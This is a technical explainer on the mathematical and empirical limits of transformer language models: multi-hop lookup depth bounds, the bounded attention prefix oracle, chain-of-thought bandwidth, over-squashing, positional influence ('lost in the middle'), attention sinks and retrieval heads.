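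The obstacle is partly timing, as with two-step factual questions. The layer forms its query from "John" before it has found "Helen", so it can't look up Helen's profession. A second layer could, and the theorem no longer holds. For larger numbers of layers, Peng and colleagues have a result that depends on a widely believed conjecture about computer memory. If the conjecture is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can reliably tell whether a chain of permitted steps connects two items once the input is large enough. The result doesn't specify how large the input must be.

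### Extending the proof to several layers

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a limit for several layers without relying on any conjecture. Their task is a chain of $L$ lookups. After the first, each one uses the previous result $i_\ell$ and an additional key $w_\ell$:

$$i_{\ell+1}=z_{\ell+1}(w_\ell,\,i_\ell)$$

The prompt contains the tables $z$ in the reverse of the order in which the model needs them, and the keys come at the very end. A position in the middle of the prompt can read an earlier table, but the causal mask hides the keys, so it cannot work out in advance which entries will matter. Chen and colleagues treat each layer as one round of messages between people who hold successive parts of the prompt. They show that $L$ layers fail if

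$$Hdp\le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where $n$ is now the number of tokens in the prompt. With $L+1$ layers, a small model can solve the task. Without the causal mask, about $\log L$ layers are enough.

The theorem shows that, for this task, compensating for a missing layer requires an extremely large increase in width as the input grows. But it does not apply to texts of realistic length. With the sizes used above, $Hdp$ is 65,536, or $2^{16}$. For two layers, the exponent on the right is 1/256, so the theorem applies only to prompts of at least $2^{4096}$ tokens, a number with 1,234 digits.

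### Following k links in about log k layers

Some chains need far fewer layers than they have steps. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a task that repeats one lookup, or hop. In each hop, the model finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current letter and moves to the letter after it. In "baebcabebdea", the last letter is "a". The previous "a" is followed by "b", so the answer after one hop is "b". The "b" before that one is followed by "c", so the answer after two hops is "c".

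They proved that a transformer with a causal mask can follow $k$ hops with one head per layer, vectors of a fixed size and only

$$\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor+2$$

layers. The trick is easiest to see in a chain of variables, here adapted from the blog post *More Layers Unlock 2n Transformer Context Depth with Divide and Conquer*:

a = 1, b = a, c = b, d = c, e = d, f = e, g = f, h = g

Each variable after the first takes the value of the one before it. A model that follows one link at a time needs eight lookups to find the value of h. But a transformer updates all positions in parallel, so every variable can trace its own origin while h does the same:

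| Round of lookups | d traced back to | f traced back to | h traced back to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | e | g |
| 2 | b | d | f |
| 3 | 1 | b | d |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In round 3, h reads the state at f, which already points to d. In round 4, h reads the state at d, which already contains the value 1. Each round doubles the distance covered. The model also needs one layer to match the two occurrences of each letter, so it needs five layers in total, as the formula gives for $k=8$.

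The doubling works because every link is known before the question. In Chen and colleagues' task, the links depend on keys at the end of the prompt, so the model cannot compute any part of the answer at earlier positions.

Sanford and colleagues also showed that models of limited width need a number of layers at least proportional to $\log k$, assuming a standard conjecture about parallel computing. A single-layer model can write out intermediate steps instead, but it then needs at least $k$ tokens unless the layer is very large.

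Small models can learn the doubling. Sanford and colleagues trained models with two to six layers on sequences of 100 letters. Four layers handled up to 4 hops, five handled 8 and six handled 16, as the formula predicts, and the attention patterns resembled those in the proof. The blog post reports similar growth for models with two heads per layer that tracked four variable chains at once. The two-layer model was perfect up to 2 steps, while the five-layer model began to make more errors only somewhere above 20 steps, which is further than doubling alone would reach. The model had also learned to skip links when several assignments in the same chain came in a row.

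The post describes a few informal trials from July 2025 in which Claude and GPT-4o were given a chain of eight steps and told to answer before explaining. Both kept giving one of two wrong values, although the five-layer model solved the same puzzle. The versions tested are now old. The post's tentative explanation is that ordinary training text rarely rewards long chains of lookups within one token, so large models never learn to do them.

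### What a model needs to learn a chain of lookups

The effect of training is easier to study in models trained from scratch. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, invented a population of 500 people linked by 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model on all the individual facts and on a sample of questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", then tested it on questions it had not seen. The prompt did not include the facts, so the model had to recall them from its weights and answer immediately.

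The model learned to answer two-, three- and four-step questions perfectly, but the amount of training it needed rose steeply with the number of steps. The table gives the smallest number of training questions tested that produced an accuracy above 80%.

| Steps | Possible questions | Training questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
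| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Accuracy was 6.3% with a million four-step questions and 100% with two million. Starting from a pretrained GPT-2 did not remove the growth, and neither did using models with up to 770 million parameters, which the researchers tested on a smaller population.

The model seems to need so many training questions because of the number of possible combinations of relations, not the length of the chain. When Yao and colleagues fixed the first two relations in every four-step question, 20,000 questions were enough. Teaching the model two-step questions first, then three-step and finally four-step ones also reduced the number of four-step questions it needed from two million to 100,000. Mixing the easier questions in from the start helped much less.

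The researchers varied the number of layers using the smaller population, which had 250 people and 10 relations. For each number of steps, they used enough data for the 12-layer model.

| Steps | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

Activation patching showed that the 12-layer model found the bridge entities one after another in successive layers at the last token, and did not use doubling. This may be because the relations come before the name in these questions. To combine "the teacher of the instructor of" before the name appears, a position would have to hold the result for each of the 100 possible people.

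Yao and colleagues also prove that the number of layers has to satisfy

$$L\ge\frac{k}{8pdH}$$

for some sets of relations, provided that the attention weights do not depend on the person in the question. This bound is too weak to explain the table. For a model with GPT-2's width of 768, 12 heads and 16-bit numbers, it demands a second layer only when a question has more than a million steps. The two-layer models' failures with three steps therefore reflect what training found with the available data, and the theorem doesn't show that a better set of weights is impossible. The bound of Chen and colleagues doesn't help either, because it applies only to lookups that take an additional key.

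### The bounded attention prefix oracle

The theorems so far give the number of bits that a network's size would allow it to pass. *Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that trained models can accurately pass far fewer. It calls this smaller number the effective bandwidth and conjectures that it is a small constant, whatever the length of the text.

To work out which problems would then be hard, they define the bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO. It divides an input $x_1\dots x_n$ at some position $k$ into a prefix and a suffix and has three parts:

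1. The prefix oracle $f$ sees only the prefix and sends a summary of $a$ bits.
2. The attention function $g$ sees the suffix and one prefix token at a time, with its position, and decides whether to select that token. At most $b$ selected tokens get through. If $g$ selects more, any $b$ of them may arrive.
3. The suffix oracle $h$ receives the summary, the selected tokens $G$ and the suffix, and gives the answer.

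The BAPO solves a problem $P$ if

$$h\big(f(x_1\dots x_k),\,G,\,x_{k+1}\dots x_n,\,k\big)=P(x_1\dots x_n)$$

for every input, every place to divide it and every set of tokens that might arrive. The summary stands for what earlier positions compute before they can know what follows, as the causal mask requires. The selected tokens stand for what later positions look up once they know what they need. All three parts have unlimited computing power, so only the amount of communication counts.

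Schnabel and colleagues call a problem BAPO-easy if fixed values of $a$ and $b$ are enough for inputs of any length, and BAPO-hard otherwise. The table shows how much communication is enough for some of the problems.

| Problem | Summary | Selected tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Index: which bit is at position $i$? | none | 1 |
| Equality: are two strings of bits the same? | 1 bit | 1 |
| Following a fixed set of rules with $Q$ possible states | $\log_2 Q$ bits, rounded up | none |
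| Majority: are there more ones than zeros? | $\log_2 n$ bits, rounded up | none |
| Reachability: does a path lead from $s$ to $t$? | the whole prefix | none |

Index, which required Alice to send her entire string, becomes easy because the number $i$ comes at the end of the input, where $g$ has access to it and can select position $i$. Finding one planted sentence in a long text is a similar problem. Equality is easy because a single pair of different bits shows that the strings differ.

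Majority is hard because no small set of tokens determines the answer. The prefix oracle can count the ones, but the count takes more bits as the text grows. The proof that a much shorter summary fails uses many prefixes with different counts. They all contain the same large set of decoy tokens, placed where $g$ would select them, so the selected tokens can be identical for every prefix. If the summary is too short to distinguish the counts, $h$ receives the same input for two of the prefixes, even though some suffix gives a majority of ones after one but not the other. This holds even if the number of selected tokens grows almost as fast as the text.

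In reachability, the input lists the connections of a network, followed by two points, $s$ and $t$. The prefix oracle's summary is computed before those points appear, so it has to cover every pair. If ten separate paths lead from ten starting points to ten destinations, there are 10! (about 3.6 million) ways to match starts with destinations. Distinguishing them takes 22 bits, and larger networks need more. Selecting tokens doesn't solve the problem, because $g$ is applied to each connection separately and so can't identify which ones lie on the path. Schnabel and colleagues also allowed several rounds of selection, which corresponds more closely to a model with several layers, but reachability and majority stayed hard for any fixed number of rounds.

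### Tests on GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini

Schnabel and colleagues tested two sizes each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, and had them answer without reasoning first. For each problem they used inputs of four sizes, from $n=6$ to about 200, with 100 examples per size. Most models stayed accurate on the easy problems at every size. On the hard ones, accuracy fell quickly as the inputs grew, and at about 200 no model did better than guessing. The same difference appeared in more practical tasks. Finding the one negative review of a hotel was much easier for the models than deciding whether most reviews were positive, and they had trouble tracing the value of a variable through a program.

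The classification predicted these failures well, but low bandwidth may not be their cause. A count up to 200 takes only 8 bits, so if bandwidth alone explained the errors on majority, the models would have been unable to pass even 8 bits. That limit seems too low, because in Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the states at a single comma represented about six unrelated words from a list, which take many more bits to specify. Counting may instead be difficult because a head that attends equally to all tokens obtains the proportion of ones. In the longest lists that proportion was about 0.502 or 0.498, a difference that is easy to lose in later processing. Schnabel and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what causes the limit.

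A BAPO also does not account for the number of steps a computation takes, because its parts can compute anything. The variable puzzle from the blog post has only four chains and 26 letters. A summary of the text so far needs to record only which letter is at the end of each chain, which takes about 19 bits however long the text is. The puzzle is therefore BAPO-easy, but the chatbots still failed after eight steps. A BAPO-easy problem can also be difficult in practice for other reasons. The models did poorly at deciding whether two strings of bits both had a 1 at the same place, which the researchers attribute to trouble tracking positions.

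### Chain of thought needs 2 bits and 3 tokens

A model that can write intermediate results has to solve only a small part of the problem with each token. Schnabel and colleagues proved that a BAPO with a 2-bit summary and 3 selected tokens can solve any yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve, if it can write intermediate results.

In the proof, the BAPO imitates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can run any algorithm. The machine has a tape of symbols and a head that reads and changes one symbol at a time by fixed rules. After each step of the machine, the BAPO writes out the whole tape again, with a marker that records the head's position and the machine's state. Almost every symbol is the same as in the previous version. To write the next symbol, the BAPO has to look up three tokens from that version: the symbol at the same position, the one before it and the marker.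 The two bits of summary identify the symbol under the head, and the rules determine the rest.

This reduces how much information has to pass between positions at any one time, but not the total work. The number of tokens grows with the number of steps times the length of the tape, which may be impractically large. The theorem also doesn't show that a language model will find a suitable way to divide a problem. When the older models were allowed to reason in up to 250 words, their accuracy on the hard problems improved only modestly. Two models trained to reason at length, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did very well but used thousands of tokens, sometimes more than 10,000.

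Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Reasoning about Reasoning* that with constant bandwidth, majority and reachability require a number of reasoning tokens at least proportional to the length of the input. The proof again uses decoys, but now the two inputs must look the same at every step of the reasoning. Some hard problems require fewer tokens. For example, a model has to write only $k$ tokens to follow $k$ pointers through a table, even if the table is much longer.

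Tomlinson and colleagues also found a flaw in the original definition. If the input appears twice in a row, a BAPO with a 1-bit summary can solve any yes-or-no problem, because one side of the division always contains a complete copy and can use its unlimited computing power to find the answer. Repeating a prompt doesn't let a real model solve every such problem, so they required the prefix oracle's summary to be computable with the same limited bandwidth. The known easy and hard problems stay in the same classes under this rule.

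### Is the effective bandwidth a small constant?

The 2026 experiments repeated the test on a newer model, GPT-5.2, with inputs from $n=5$ to $n=101$ and 500 examples per size. Besides majority and reachability, they included a third hard problem, finding two numbers in a list that match a given third. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to chance on all three within this range. With reasoning, even at the lowest setting, it was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the input. On easy problems such as comparing two strings, GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect without reasoning.

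Limiting the length of the reasoning affected accuracy as the theory predicts. The researchers turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and asked it to reason within its answer, using a set number of words. On reachability and the matching problem, 50 or 100 words were too few for the larger inputs, while 200 words gave nearly perfect accuracy at $n=101$. On majority, GPT-5.2 often refused to count one item at a time or jumped to a wrong total, although counting this way would have worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000–9,000 reasoning tokens on the largest majority problems and got only about three quarters of them right.

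These results fit the conjecture and show that failures without reasoning persisted in a much stronger model than GPT-4o, but they don't establish that the bandwidth is constant. A bandwidth that grows slowly with the length of the text could produce the same failures at $n=101$, and so could difficulty with exact counting or with following long paths. GPT-5.2 is also no longer OpenAI's newest model. To measure the bandwidth more directly, researchers could keep the length of the text fixed and ask a model to follow rules with 2, 4, 8 and more possible states. Each doubling adds one bit to the summary. If they repeated the test with longer texts and accuracy still dropped at the same number of states, that would be much stronger evidence for a constant bandwidth.

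Even then, the constant might be a property of a particular set of weights rather than of the architecture. Yao and colleagues' small models went from almost complete failure to perfect accuracy on four-step questions once they were trained on enough examples, with no change in size. Schnabel and colleagues suggest that training may favour a low bandwidth, because a model that depends on few tokens at a time may generalize better to new text.

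## Why an input token's influence depends on its place in the sequence

Suppose a 1,000-token text mentions "Tuesday" once and ends with a question about the day. An attention head at the last position can read "Tuesday" in a single step, wherever it occurs. Information about the day can also reach the last position indirectly, through other positions, and the number and strength of these indirect paths depend on where the word appears.

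### Influence as a derivative

To compare places, researchers calculate how much the final vector would change if one input token changed slightly. Let $y_n$ be the top-layer state at the last position, $n$, after normalization. The influence of token $i$ is the size of a derivative:

$$\text{influence}(i)=\left\|\frac{\partial y_n}{\partial h_i^0}\right\|$$

If the influence is zero, a tiny change to the embedding of token $i$ doesn't change the final vector. A large influence doesn't mean that the model makes good use of the token, because the change in the final vector may be irrelevant to the answer.

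### Counting paths

Take five tokens and three attention layers. Content that affects the prediction has to be at position 5 after layer 3, and the causal mask lets it only stay where it is or move to a later position. Content from token 5 can only stay, so it has one path. Content from token 4 can move to position 5 in layer 1, 2 or 3, which makes three paths. From the first token to the last, the counts are 15, 10, 6, 3 and 1. In general, with $n$ tokens and $L$ layers, token $i$ has

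$$\binom{n-i+L-1}{L-1}$$

paths. In a 32-layer model with a text of 1,000 tokens, the first token has about $10^{59}$ paths and the last token still has one.

A token's influence depends on the weights of its paths as well as their number. As in attention rollout, the weight of a path is the product of the weights of its steps. If every position after the first gives 90% of its attention to itself in all three layers, and we ignore the residual stream, the single path from token 5 has $0.9^3$, or 73%, of the total weight. The other 34 paths share the remaining 27%.

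### The over-squashing bound

The term over-squashing comes from graph neural networks, which pass information between linked nodes. Lee (2025) explains in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* that if every node has $k$ neighbours, up to $k^{\ell}$ signals can reach a node after $\ell$ layers, all of which have to fit into a fixed-size vector. Signals can also be lost over short distances when only a few links join two dense clusters, because everything that passes between the clusters has to share those links. In a standard transformer, each position can read every earlier one directly, so information doesn't have to pass through a few shared links, but tokens still differ in how many paths they have to the last position.

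Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, turned the weighted path count into an upper limit on influence. In the notation used here, it is

$$\left\|\frac{\partial y_n}{\partial h_i^0}\right\|\le C\sum_{i=k_0\le k_1\le\dots\le k_L=n}\;\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\frac{a^{\ell}_{k_\ell,k_{\ell-1}}}{\beta}+\delta_{k_\ell,k_{\ell-1}}\right)$$

The sum runs over all paths from token $i$ to the last position, and the product multiplies the weights along one path. The term $\delta$ is 1 if the content stays at the same position and 0 otherwise, so it represents the residual stream. The constant $C$ covers the MLPs and the remaining normalization steps.

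Barbero and colleagues derive the bound by assuming that normalization divides by a constant, $\beta$, although in a real model the divisor depends on the state. They also assume that the attention weights do not depend on the input, so the bound leaves out the influence a token has by changing which positions later heads attend to. They made both assumptions to keep the formula simple and consider neither strictly necessary.

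The formula gives an upper limit on a token's influence, so it can show that the influence is small but not that it is large. It adds up the sizes of all contributions, but in the model, contributions from different paths can cancel. The first token's 15 paths therefore give its content more chances to arrive but don't guarantee that it does.

Barbero and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini 1.5 on strings of ones with a single zero. The model was much better at naming the first digit of "011…1" than the last digit of "11…10". At about 300 digits, it began to answer "one" for the final zero. A hint that the digit might not be a 1 improved the answers considerably, and so did replacing the run of ones with alternating ones and zeros. The researchers attribute all three results to the bound, but they did not measure the derivative in Gemini. The result for alternating strings is also hard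 to interpret, because half of their digits are zeros.

### Representational collapse

Over-squashing concerns small changes to one token. In representational collapse, the final vectors of two different texts become too close to tell apart. Barbero and colleagues compare a text with a copy in which the last token appears once more. They prove that the final vectors of the two texts become arbitrarily close as the text grows, provided that the embeddings are bounded and the effect of the position signals fades to zero with distance.

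A single layer with uniform attention shows why repeating the last token has little effect in a long sequence. If the last token contributes a value of 1 and all others contribute 0, the average over $n$ tokens is $1/n$, and repeating the last token changes it to $2/(n+1)$. For $n=10$ these averages are 0.10 and 0.18, but for $n=1{,}000$ they are 0.001 and 0.002. The residual stream adds no difference because both texts end in the same token. The proof requires matching last tokens, since different ones could keep the vectors apart. The next layer then starts from nearly equal states, and the same argument applies.

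Rounding makes the problem worse. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many models use, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. The injectivity theorem guarantees that the two vectors differ in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make them identical. Reducing the precision further to save computation should make this happen in shorter sequences.

Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B by asking it to count the ones in two strings that differed by a single 1. By about 50 digits, the difference between the final states was close to the limit of the number format's precision. With random digits that ended in either one or two ones, the difference continued to shrink, but more slowly. In a copying task, inserting a comma after every third digit kept the states well separated. The commas break up the run of identical tokens, which helps attention heads tell the positions apart.

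The theorem applies to repeated endings, so it doesn't show that a model must lose a fact from the first page. A single distant word is diluted in a similar way unless an attention head gives it a large share of attention. The theorem also depends on its condition on position signals. Barbero and colleagues give an example in which two alternating patterns of attention scores never converge, so a suitable position encoding might avoid the collapse.

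### The weak middle before training

In many tests, language models use text from the start or end of the input better than text from the middle. A graph of accuracy against position is U-shaped, an effect known as "lost in the middle". Path counting may explain the higher accuracy at the start but not at the end, because the last tokens have the fewest paths. Barbero and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy at the end to models learning during training to prefer recent text.

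Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that both arms exist before training. In an untrained model, queries and keys are random and their scaled dot products are close to zero. Position $t$ therefore gives about the same weight, $1/t$, to each of the $t$ positions it can read. Chowdhury leaves out the MLPs and writes a layer as

$$N=(1-\alpha)I+\alpha M,\qquad M_{t,j}=\frac1t\ \text{ for } j\le t$$

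The identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual stream, and $\alpha$ is the share of the new state that comes from attention. After $L$ layers, the influence of token $j$ on the last position is the entry of $N^L$ in row $n$ and column $j$. For five tokens and three layers, this gives:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of paths | 15 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
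| Influence with attention only ($\alpha=1$) | 67% | 21% | 8% | 3% | 1% |
| Influence with an equal residual share ($\alpha=0.5$) | 33% | 20% | 14% | 11% | 22% |

With attention alone, a token's influence falls steadily from the first position to the last. The residual stream increases the last token's influence because that token's content can stay at its own position through every layer.

For long texts, Chowdhury replaces the token number with its relative place $x=j/n$, which runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The influence density is then

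$$\rho(x)=(1-\alpha)^L\,\delta(1-x)+\sum_{r=1}^{L}\binom{L}{r}\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{L-r}\,\frac{1}{(r-1)!}\left(\ln\frac1x\right)^{r-1}$$

Here $r$ is the number of layers in which the content passes through attention. In the other $L-r$ layers, the content travels along the residual stream. The sum is largest at the start of the sequence and falls toward the end. The first term is a spike at exactly the last token.

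Chowdhury measured the derivative in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model on 2,048-token texts and found a rank correlation of 0.99 with the formula. Switching off the model's rotary position encoding changed almost nothing, because random vectors have equally random dot products after rotation. The derivative had the same shape in untrained GPT-2 models, which encode position differently.

The result is U-shaped only in a limited sense. In the formula, the weakest token is the one just before the last, as with token 4 in the table, so the right arm is a single token wide. Chowdhury describes the middle as a "dead zone" where influence shrinks with the factorial of the number of layers, but this applies to attention without a residual stream. For 24 layers, the attention-only formula puts the density at the midpoint at about $10^{-26}$ of the average. In the real untrained model, the highest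 influence was only about 100 times the lowest.

After training, the ratio was about 1,000. The right arm had also spread over the last 10–15% of the text, and new spikes had appeared where one document ended and another began. Chowdhury argues that training does not remove the valley because the gradient that would train a model to use middle tokens is weakest there. That is plausible, but a similar shape before and after training doesn't prove the cause is the same. Trained heads no longer attend uniformly, and recent words are often more useful than distant ones for predicting ordinary text. Chowdhury suggests training models on data that often requires information from the middle. If the valley then disappeared quickly, the architecture would be only a weak obstacle to using middle tokens.

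### A different residual share in every layer

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, try to predict the broader U of trained models. They start from attention rollout, but instead of always counting half of each state as coming from attention, they use a separate share $\lambda_\ell$ for each layer:

$$R^{\ell}=(1-\lambda_\ell)I+\lambda_\ell A^{\ell}$$

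The matrix $A^{\ell}$ describes how attention moves content in layer $\ell$, and the attention share $\lambda_\ell$ is calculated from the lengths of the vectors in a normal run. For example, if a state of length 4 receives a perpendicular update of length 3, the new state has length 5 and the attention share is $(5+3-4)/(2\times5)=0.4$.

Researchers have proved that three parts of the architecture shift influence, assuming that later positions tend to read from later positions. Each additional layer under the causal mask shifts it toward the start of the text, while a stronger residual stream or a position encoding that favours recent tokens shifts it toward the end. The proofs give the direction of each shift but not the balance between them. The same researchers construct a three-token case that meets the assumption, but in which the middle token has 84% of the influence because the last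 position reads mainly from it.

The theory also addresses a mismatch between an earlier theorem and real models. Xinyi Wu and colleagues proved in 2025 that, with attention alone, all influence moves to the first token as the number of layers grows without limit. Herasimchyk and colleagues show that, with bounded weights, whether this happens depends on the sum of the shares $\lambda_\ell$. If the sum is infinite, all influence moves to the first token, but if it is finite, later tokens keep some. Real models have finitely many layers, so the theorem describes a tendency and doesn't determine their influence profiles.

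Researchers compared predicted with measured influence for ten models on three collections of text, using inputs of 256 tokens. They measured error as how far influence would have to move, as a fraction of the text's length, to turn the predicted profile into the measured one. The average error was 0.62 with attention alone, 0.60 with a fixed half and 0.09 with measured shares. For inputs of 2,048 tokens, the measured shares still gave the best prediction for every model. The advantage also remained when the researchers measured influence by blanking out tokens instead of taking derivatives.

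They then multiplied the output of every attention layer by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models. Before measuring the effect, they predicted whether the first and last tenths of the text would gain or lose influence. All 24 predictions were in the right direction, although the changes were mostly smaller than predicted and four were too small to distinguish from zero.

Chowdhury objects that shares measured in trained models cannot show what the architecture does on its own. Herasimchyk and colleagues reply, in effect, that a model with uniform attention raises influence only at the last token, not across a broad stretch near the end. Both objections are sound. Half of the models use ALiBi, an encoding that lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. For these models, the researchers removed all content from the scores and kept only the mask and the distance penalty. The prediction was still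 close, with an error of 0.03 for one Falcon model. For models with rotary encoding, they could not separate position from content and had to use average attention patterns from the trained models. The case for an architectural cause is therefore stronger for ALiBi models. Neither paper shows that low influence causes the errors observed with text in the middle of the input.

### Why the U-shape is not universal

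In *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, Huan and Yuan (2026) examine whether causal masking and residual connections must produce a U-shaped influence curve across input positions. They measure influence by the squared derivative of the training loss with respect to the input at each position. They conclude that neither mechanism on its own produces the effect in every model, and give simple counterexamples.

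If a transformer's attention layers have a causal mask but all their value matrices are zero, early tokens keep all their paths through the network but gain no advantage, because attention moves no information along those paths. If the network only copies each state from layer to layer, and the loss counts the predictions at all positions equally, every token has the same influence and the residual connections create no preference for recent text.

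The second example points to an assumption in the other theories, that only influence on the last position matters. This is appropriate when a model answers a question at the end of a prompt. The residual stream then favours the last token because that token's content is already at the last position. In ordinary training, the model makes a prediction at each position, so each token is the most recent one for some prediction.

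Huan and Yuan also show that contributions can cancel. Suppose content arriving through the residual stream has strengths 1, ½ and 1 at the start, middle and end, and content arriving through attention has strengths −1, ½ and −1. The squared strengths of each form a U, but the sums are 0, 1 and 0, so only the middle has any influence. Exact cancellation is unlikely in a real model, and the copying network is useless for language. These examples show that the U is not universal, but they do not contradict Chowdhury's result for uniform attention or the measurements in trained models. Huan and Yuan give sufficient conditions for a U, but researchers would have to check them for each model and task.

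### Attention parked on the first token

In trained models, many heads give most of their attention to the first token, called an attention sink, even when it only marks the beginning of the text. Each attention layer averages content from several positions, and over many layers this can make the states at different positions too similar to be useful. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that attending to the first token protects models from this excessive mixing.

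Attention weights sum to one, so a head must attend somewhere even when no token is relevant. The beginning-of-sequence marker is convenient for this because it can attend only to itself, so its states are the same for every text. In one Gemma 7B attention head that the researchers examined, the marker also had the smallest value vector, so attending to it added little to the residual stream. This head attended sharply when the preceding token was an apostrophe and otherwise attended to the marker.

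Barbero and colleagues extended the over-squashing bound to models with several heads. At each step of a path, the weights from all heads add up, so more heads, more layers and longer texts allow small changes to spread further. Attention sinks limit this spread. When a head puts 90% of its attention on the first token, only 10% is left for links between the other tokens. They therefore expected more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts.

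As predicted, attention sinks were more common in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads that gave the first token more than 80% of their attention on average was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% in the one with 70 billion and 78% in the one with 405 billion. Among small models of 120 million parameters trained on the same number of tokens, those trained on texts of 128 tokens developed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts developed many. The result for text length is stronger evidence than the result for model size, because the Llama models differ in much more than their tendency to mix information between tokens. A larger model may, for example, have more specialised heads that are idle on most tokens.

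To test the effect on mixing, the researchers changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the change through Gemma 7B. When they removed the beginning marker, the change spread much further and the attention patterns became more even. However, some of the extra spread could come from general damage to the model. In a small model trained with the marker always in first place, removing it reduced the share of heads with a sink from 91% to almost zero, but also raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

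Models trained without a beginning marker avoid this problem. In one such model, 65% of heads still used the first token as a sink, whatever that token was. This supports the view that heads need somewhere to direct unneeded attention and that the first position suits this purpose. It doesn't show that sinks exist only to prevent over-mixing, since a head that is useful only after apostrophes would need a sink at other tokens even in a model with no risk of collapse.

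The same experiments cast doubt on Chowdhury's claim that the strong influence of early tokens before training is the origin of attention sinks. Untrained heads attend almost uniformly, so they have no sinks. Barbero and colleagues found that sinks developed only during training. A high attention weight on the first token also doesn't imply high influence, because a small value vector can make the token's contribution negligible.

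## How reliably models use distant text as the context grows

When one distant token is relevant, an attention head has to pick it out from all the others. Every additional token takes some of the head's attention weight, so a head that finds a name among a thousand tokens may fail to find it among a million.

### The share that reaches the relevant token

The attention share is the fraction of a head's weight that falls on the relevant tokens. Suppose one relevant token scores $m$ higher than each of $N$ other tokens. The softmax then gives it a share of

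$$a=\frac{e^{m}}{e^{m}+N}$$

With a margin of 10, the share is 96% for $N=1{,}000$, 41% for 32,000 and 2% for a million. Solving for the margin shows how much a head needs to keep a given share:

$$m=\ln N+\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

To receive 90% of the attention, a token needs a score margin over the others of 9.1 in a context of a thousand tokens, 12.6 in one of 32,000 and 16.0 in one of a million. The margin grows with the logarithm of the context length, so a context a thousand times as long needs a margin only about 7 larger.

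In real text, the other tokens' scores vary. A token that scores 5 below the relevant token gets as much attention weight as 148 tokens that each score 10 below the relevant token. If even one other token has the same score as the relevant token, the relevant token's share of the weight is at most half, however short the text is. That share therefore depends much more on how closely other tokens match the query than on how many there are.

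*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that when an attention head reads the whole text, the weight on each token shrinks toward zero as the text grows. This is because the attention scores in every layer of a model with a finite vocabulary stay within fixed bounds. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most $\delta$, no token's weight can exceed $e^{\delta}/N$ in a text of $N$ tokens. The theorem does not establish the length at which this starts to matter. If the relevant token's score were 20 higher than every other token's, it would still receive 99.8% of the weight at a million tokens.

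### Retrieval heads

A small group of heads does most of the work of finding stated facts. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for them with the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model has to repeat a sentence (the needle) that someone has planted in a long, unrelated text. They counted a head as copying a token if, at the moment the model wrote that token, the head attended most to the same token in the needle. With $k$ for the needle's tokens and $g_h$ for those that head $h$ copied, the retrieval score is

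$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}$$

The researchers ran about 600 tests per model, on texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Only 3–6% of heads scored above 0.1, and 45–73% scored zero.

Switching off the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's needle-test score to below 50%. Switching off random other heads lowered scores much less. With only the strongest heads off, a model often repeated part of the needle, for example saying to eat a sandwich but leaving out which park to eat it in. With more heads off, it invented an answer. When models invented answers, their retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, as inactive heads do.

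Further training on long texts seems to reuse these heads instead of creating new ones. Head scores in a base model correlated above 0.8 with those in versions that developers had trained further, compared with less than 0.1 between model families. One pair was Llama 2, which accepts 4,096 tokens, and a version extended to 80,000.

Switching off retrieval heads also hurt a model's answers when it wrote out its reasoning, because it then had to look back at the question and its own earlier text. It made little difference when the model answered directly. But the score used to pick these heads detects only literal copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score can miss heads that retrieve by meaning, and that the heads it picks may not be the important ones in other kinds of text.

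### Rotary encoding over long distances

A retrieval head has to give the needle a high score wherever it stands, and rotary position encoding can interfere with this. It rotates the numbers in each query and key two at a time, each pair at its own speed, so the score depends on the distance $m$ between the two tokens:

$$S(m)=\sum_{n=0}^{h-1} r_n\cos(m\,\omega_n+\varphi_n),\qquad \omega_n=B^{-n/h}$$

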